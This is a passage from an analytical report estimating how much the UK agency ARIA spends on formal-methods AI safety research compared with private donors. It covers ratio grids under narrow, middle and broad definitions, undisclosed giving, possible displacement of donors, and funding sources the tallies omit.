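Staff estimates are most useful where no grant has been published. The largest agenda in the 2024 review is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback. It has more than 1,000 staff but no funding figure, because AI companies pay for most of it out of their own budgets. A tally of grants would miss nearly all of these people, as well as university lecturers who work on verification as part of their ordinary jobs and teams whose donors never published their gifts.

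McAleese estimates what each of four companies spends by multiplying the estimated size of its safety team by a typical salary and then by two. Anthropic, for example, had perhaps 10 to 40 safety staff at about $600,000 each, which gives a range of $6.2 million to $32 million after allowing for uncertainty in both numbers. The estimate for all four companies together is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

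The doubling is uncertain. McAleese based it on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, so a researcher paid $200,000 would cost $320,000 at MIRI and $660,000 at Redwood. The estimate is also several years out of date for AI companies, which have grown enormously since.

Grant totals are more informative than head counts when money pays for things other than staff. Six of ARIA's cybersecurity teams, which spend heavily on computing, would add only 12 to 24 people to a head count but £15 million to £21 million to a total of awards. A head count also doesn't show who pays. If a university, ARIA and a private donor each cover a third of someone's salary, the head count includes one person, even though losing any of the three funders could end the work.

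### Tallies since 2024

Arb Research's 2025 review covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and included about 800 links, up from about 300 in the 2024 review. They stopped collecting public funding data, so the new review can't be used to update the $10 million figure. Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

The new edition's entry on the *Guaranteed-Safe AI* agenda gives an estimate of 10 to 100 full-time equivalent staff. The 2024 estimate was 10 to 50. This is weak evidence of growth, since a constant staff of 40 would fit both ranges.

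The staff numbers for different agendas also can't simply be added up, because Arb Research can list the same person under several agendas. LawZero, for instance, is listed under guaranteed safe AI, while its main project, Scientist AI, has its own entry.

Looking for research instead of grants helps find groups that funders' lists miss. Arb Research names the Beneficial AI Foundation, whose money had shown up only in tax returns, under this agenda. The entry's outputs include a benchmark for AI-written verified programs by Max Tegmark, the foundation's president, and 12 co-authors.

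The new edition is less suited to tracking ARIA because it leaves out security, resilience and automated cybersecurity, and Safeguarded AI's main application is now in that area. If the next edition keeps the same scope, ARIA's staff could appear to shrink while its spending rises.

The 2025 head count also doesn't give a philanthropic total. At $300,000 a person, the lowest cost in McAleese's table of companies, 10 to 100 people would cost $3 million to $30 million a year. ARIA recorded about $19.8 million in 2025–26 for its whole opportunity space. Subtracting that leaves between zero and about $10 million for everyone else, including other governments and universities.

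The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a more recent source on funding, and its compilers intend to update it regularly. It is organised by funder, and for funders with several causes it counts only their AI safety work. Many of the numbers are best guesses from public information.

The bulletin's compilers warn that some money may appear in more than one row, for example when a fund makes grants through Manifund. They reasonably say that this shouldn't change the overall picture much, but it could matter a great deal for formal methods. The one clear narrow grant, Mirco Giacobbe's, went through Manifund, so counting it under both Manifund and the original funder would double the total.

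## The ratio under different definitions, and how to read it

Measured by signed awards, ARIA has put between 13 and 40 times as much money as private donors into formal-methods AI safety under the narrow count, and about one and a half times as much under the broad count. The outside tallies can't be used to calculate either figure, because none separates ARIA's money from private money within this subject.

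The formula is

ratio = A ÷ (P + U)

where A is ARIA's sum, P is the philanthropic money identified in funders' lists, and U is the estimate of undisclosed donations. Above 1, ARIA's side is larger. U is a range, so the ratio is a range too, and the lowest estimate of U gives the highest ratio.

### The grid

The ratio has to use the same definition for ARIA's spending and for philanthropic spending. ARIA's awards to June 2026 are already divided by definition, but its £59 million budget and its £16.9 million of expenditure to March 2026 are not. The budget, for example, also pays for six social science teams. The figures below therefore assume that the budget and the expenditure divide in the same proportions as the awards: 42 per cent narrow, 67 per cent middle and 70 per cent broad.

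On the private side, the figures leave out XTX's gift to Imperial College London, which came in October 2026.

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's budget | £25.0 million | £39.4 million | £41.6 million |
| ARIA's awards | £20.4 million | £32.1 million | £33.9 million |
| ARIA's expenditure | £7.2 million | £11.3 million | £11.9 million |
| Identified philanthropy (P) | £0.094 million | £0.094 million | £20.9 million |
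| Undisclosed philanthropy (U) | £0.41–1.46 million | £0.41–1.46 million | £0.84–2.05 million |

For ARIA's awards under the narrow count, the two ends of the range are:

£20.4 million ÷ (£0.094 million + £0.41 million) = 40

£20.4 million ÷ (£0.094 million + £1.46 million) = 13

The same calculation gives the rest of the grid:

| ARIA's sum | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16–49 | 25–78 | 1.8–1.9 |
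| Awards | 13–40 | 21–63 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Expenditure | 5–14 | 7–22 | 0.5 |

The ratios use an exchange rate of $1.36 to the pound. One of the outside tallies uses $1.27, which would make every ratio about 7 per cent lower, a trivial difference compared with the other uncertainties.

The division of expenditure is the weakest input. Most of the large contract increases from April to June 2026 fall in the middle count, but none of that money could have been spent by March. Dividing it using only contracts signed by March would raise ARIA's narrow expenditure to about £9.2 million and lower its middle expenditure to about £9.3 million.

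### Which cells compare like with like

The awards row gives the most reliable comparison, because both sides mostly report the full value of grants that may run for several years. Even so, the narrow ratio is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Counting only the ARIA contracts that clearly fit would lower the bottom of the range from 13 to 9.

The choice of dates affects the ratio even more. The grid includes the Beneficial AI Foundation's income from 2023, before ARIA's first call, because the foundation still held most of it when 2024 began. Counting only gifts made since then would put the narrow ratio between 110 and 217, because the private total is so small that the date of one gift can change the ratio tenfold.

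The budget row compares ARIA's planned spending up to the end of 2027 with grants that donors had already made by June 2026. For the broad count, a fairer private figure is £35.8 million, which includes the AI for Math Fund's later commitments and the Imperial gift. Using it lowers the ratio from almost 2 to about 1.1. No similar figure exists for the narrow count, so its ratio of 16–49 is best ignored.

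The expenditure row has the opposite fault. It compares the cost of work ARIA's teams had done by March with the full value of private grants, including money recipients had not yet spent. Switching from expenditure to budget multiplies every ratio in the grid by about 3.5 (59 ÷ 16.9), although the amount of research is the same.

Combining several of these mistakes can produce a strikingly high ratio. Dividing ARIA's whole budget by the one 2025 grant that clearly fits the narrow definition gives about 630. This compares more than three years of planned spending, including social science, with a single private grant from one year.

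Old listings can inflate ARIA's side as well. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), an entry in a database of tenders, lists the machine-learning competition as "Closed", with a budget of £18 million. A reader could easily infer that ARIA had awarded the money. Adding it to the narrow awards would raise the ratio to between 25 and 76.

An equally large error is possible on the private side. In October 2024, ARIA signed a £13.3 million contract with the British arm of Renaissance Philanthropy to work as an Activation Partner. Counting this public money as philanthropy because of the recipient's name would make private donors appear to have overtaken ARIA under the broad count.

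### When private donors come out ahead

Philanthropic spending exceeds ARIA's in only one of the nine cells, broad expenditure, probably because that cell compares ARIA's spending on work already done with grants that donors have promised. By March 2026, ARIA's recorded spending was about 48 per cent of the value of its contracts. If the recipients of private grants had spent the same share of their grants, the ratio would be about 1.1 instead of 0.5.

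Under the broad count, the two totals are still close enough that other choices can change which is larger. Counting only the ARIA contracts that clearly fit, worth £22 million, makes them almost equal. In 2025 alone, donors awarded about £20.8 million and ARIA about £14.6 million, though ARIA's figure doesn't cover the last three months of the year.

The gifts connected with XTX Markets matter most. Without them, the broad ratio for awards rises from about 1.5 to between 14 and 27.

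Under the narrow count, LawZero is the only known organisation that could change which side is larger. Its $30 million of launch funding is worth about £22 million, and including all of it would lower the ratio to about 0.9. The ratio would be 1 if between 85 and 90 per cent of the money paid for proofs or quantified guarantees. That seems unlikely, because one of LawZero's main planned products is a guardrail with no proven limit on its errors.

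### How much hidden money would close the gap

The two sides are equal when A = P + U, so the break-even amount of undisclosed giving is A − P. For ARIA's awards it is:

| Count | Break-even | Highest estimate of U | Break-even as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | £20.3 million | £1.46 million | 14 |
| Middle | £32.0 million | £1.46 million | 22 |
| Broad | £13.0 million | £2.05 million | 6 |

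The highest estimate covers only two organisations, so the true amount could well be larger. But closing the narrow gap would take about $28 million in donations missing from the totals, almost a third of the roughly $87 million that five philanthropic funders gave to all AI safety work in 2024. Dozens of small gifts probably wouldn't add up to that much unnoticed. A single very large gift could, since LawZero raised a similar sum at its launch.

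Based on ARIA's expenditure instead, the break-even is £7.1 million for the narrow count and £11.2 million for the middle one. It is negative for the broad count because identified philanthropy already exceeds that expenditure.

### Does the agenda depend on the British state?

ARIA's side supplies 93 to 98 per cent of the money the formula counts under the narrow definition. This share doesn't measure how much the research depends on the British government, because the formula leaves out companies, universities and other governments, and because recipients would respond very differently if ARIA stopped paying. The Topos Institute already had large government grants before it could have received much from ARIA. A university lecturer with a permanent post could carry on at a slower pace, while a start-up with one contract might close.

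Judging how much the agenda depends on ARIA would require knowing each recipient's total income and what happened to teams whose funding ended. ARIA created a small natural experiment when it dropped the second phase of the industrial pilots. After that, only two of the nine contracts, those of Hash and the University of Birmingham, had large listed increases by June 2026. If most of the other seven teams are still working on AI with guarantees a year later, with money from other sources, the agenda depends less on ARIA than the ratio suggests.

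How suddenly the money could stop also matters. ARIA has no obvious reason to use its 60-day break clause widely, but the clause means a recipient cannot treat the later years of an award as guaranteed. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), £202.9 million of the £370.4 million left on its signed agreements in March 2026 was due within a year.

### Have philanthropists rejected the approach?

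A small private total may mean that donors considered formal methods and turned them down, or equally that few people asked for funding. If donors funded two verification projects, that would suggest enthusiasm if four teams had applied and doubt if a hundred had, but the total would be the same.

Lists of successful grants cannot separate these cases, but rejected applications could, especially with the reasons for rejection. The most useful documents may be the applications for ARIA's cancelled £18 million award, because applicants had to show support from other funders. If several teams had secured pledges, donors were willing to pay, but if good teams had asked many donors and got no pledges, that would be evidence that donors had rejected the work.

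Philanthropic donors seem more indifferent to formal verification, or unfamiliar with it, than hostile to it. Open Philanthropy left it off its list of research areas but said the list favoured subjects its assessors knew. Jaan Tallinn's firm invested in a verification company, which would be less likely if he thought the method hopeless. Somebody also gave the Beneficial AI Foundation almost $1.9 million in its first year of fundraising.

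ARIA's spending doesn't entirely reflect confidence in the approach either. ARIA (2025) invited seed projects in this area that align with its assumptions or challenge them. It says it is funding 15 of these projects, and some may be attempts to show that the approach fails.

### Did ARIA displace private donors?

ARIA displaced philanthropic spending if donors gave less because ARIA was funding the work. Testing this requires an estimate of what donors would have given without ARIA, which can't be read from spending totals. If ARIA (2024) was right that quantitative approaches to AI safety had received very little money, there was little existing philanthropy to displace, although ARIA could still have discouraged new gifts.

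The Beneficial AI Foundation's income fell by more than 90 per cent in 2024, the year ARIA opened its first calls. This is weak evidence that ARIA displaced philanthropic funding, because the foundation began the year with almost two years' spending in reserve and so had little need to raise more.

The Topos Institute offers a slightly better test, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended grants to it in both 2024 ($213,000) and 2025 ($220,000), and ARIA signed its first award to the institute in September 2024. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore shows no sign that ARIA's funding displaced SFF's.

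However, SFF's total recommendations rose by about 80 per cent over the same period, from $19.0 million to $34.3 million. If the Topos grant had grown at the same rate, it would have been about $385,000 in 2025, $165,000 more than the actual grant. Excluding SFF's new matching pledges, the shortfall is about $76,000. ARIA's award could explain the shortfall, but so could many other things, such as stronger competition from new applicants. One recipient and two rounds are far too few to identify the cause. A proper test would follow many similar organisations, some with ARIA money and some without, for several years before and after 2024.

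ARIA's rules on costs could both discourage and encourage private funding. For its £14.2 million tools call, ARIA offered to pay up to 100 per cent of a project's costs, which could leave no gap for a donor to fill. But Innovate UK Business Connect notes that contributions from elsewhere were welcome and could strengthen a proposal, so a private pledge might have helped a team win public money. Mirco Giacobbe received private funding after ARIA had funded him.

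### Would an extra donation matter more?

A high ratio of ARIA to philanthropic spending does not show that an extra pound from donors would do more good, because the ratio does not depend on the size of the field. The ratio is 20 whether ARIA spends £2 million and donors spend £100,000, or ARIA spends £40 million and donors spend £2 million. An extra £1 million would increase total funding by 48 per cent in the first case and by 2.4 per cent in the second.

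Under the narrow count, ARIA and philanthropic funders have together awarded about £21 million to £22 million, so another £1 million would add less than 5 per cent. Its effect would probably be smaller than you would expect from the low private total alone, at least if ARIA would pay for similar projects itself.

A donor would need to know which good projects lack money and why. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects through its rolling cybersecurity call. If ARIA rejects strong proposals because its budget is running out, a donor could fund the best of them and achieve a lot. If ARIA rejects other proposals because they are weak, or because AI progress will soon make them unnecessary, the donor should probably reject them too. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning award because of AI progress.

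Donors may have more influence by funding work that ARIA is poorly placed to fund, such as maintaining the tools after 2027 or supporting critics whom a Programme Director would not choose. The case for these gifts depends on the specific gap each would fill, regardless of the size of the ratio.

### Who paid before ARIA did

The totals begin too late to include the money that supported the programme's founders while they developed its ideas. According to ARIA, Dalrymple has spent five years working out how mathematical approaches could guarantee trustworthy AI. Even if those five years end in 2026, he must have started well before ARIA hired him in October 2023. Nora Ammann has worked on making advanced AI go well for almost a decade. Before joining the programme, she founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists to study intelligent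 behaviour.

Donors may have paid for those years. This is more likely for Ammann, because research organisations like Principles of Intelligence usually depend on grants. Dalrymple co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and was a senior engineer at Twitter, so he could have used his own savings or worked on the ideas in his spare time. ARIA's short biographies list employers and projects but no funders. Records of grants to Principles of Intelligence from before 2024 and the acknowledgements in Dalrymple's early papers could show whether donors were involved.

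Suppose, for illustration, that donors supported both of them at £100,000 a year each for the three years before the programme began. That £600,000 would lower the narrow ratio for awards from 13–40 to 9–18, and would equal about 1 per cent of the £59 million that followed. If donors did pay for this early work, they may have influenced the agenda far more than their share of its later funding implies, because ARIA hires Programme Directors largely for their ideas.

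### Money from neither side

Other public programmes are the largest omission. DARPA's HACMS programme paid for some of the verified software work that ARIA now builds on. The $20 million that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024 may also have supported some formal methods.

Britain has a second programme, the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports on its first round, in which the average award was £450,000, close to the limit for an ARIA seed. If six average projects concerned proofs about AI systems, their awards would total £2.7 million, more than all the private money in the narrow count. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the project, and other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and the Canadian government's AI safety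 institute.

Venture capital, such as the $2.2 million that the London start-up Sequent raised in 2026, can employ the same engineers.

AI companies' own work is probably much larger and much harder to measure. An older estimate put the cost of safety staff at four companies at about $32 million a year, across all kinds of safety research. For commercial reasons, companies also improve their models' ability to write proofs. This spending is outside the ratio, but it has already changed ARIA's plans, as the cancelled £18 million award showed.

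The figures also leave out university salaries. No total has been published, but ten lecturers spending half their time on verification, at a full cost of £100,000 a year each, would add £500,000 a year. That is about as much as the lowest estimate of all private narrow funding over the whole period.

Free computing and software are even harder to trace. Google DeepMind, an ARIA Activation Partner that receives no money from ARIA, helps ARIA's researchers use its AI tools, but nobody has published a value for this help. ARIA's cybersecurity teams can each budget up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle, or about £1.3 million over a full year. A company that gave one team that much computing for free would contribute more than ten times the value of the one clear narrow grant, and nobody would have to report it in a grant list.
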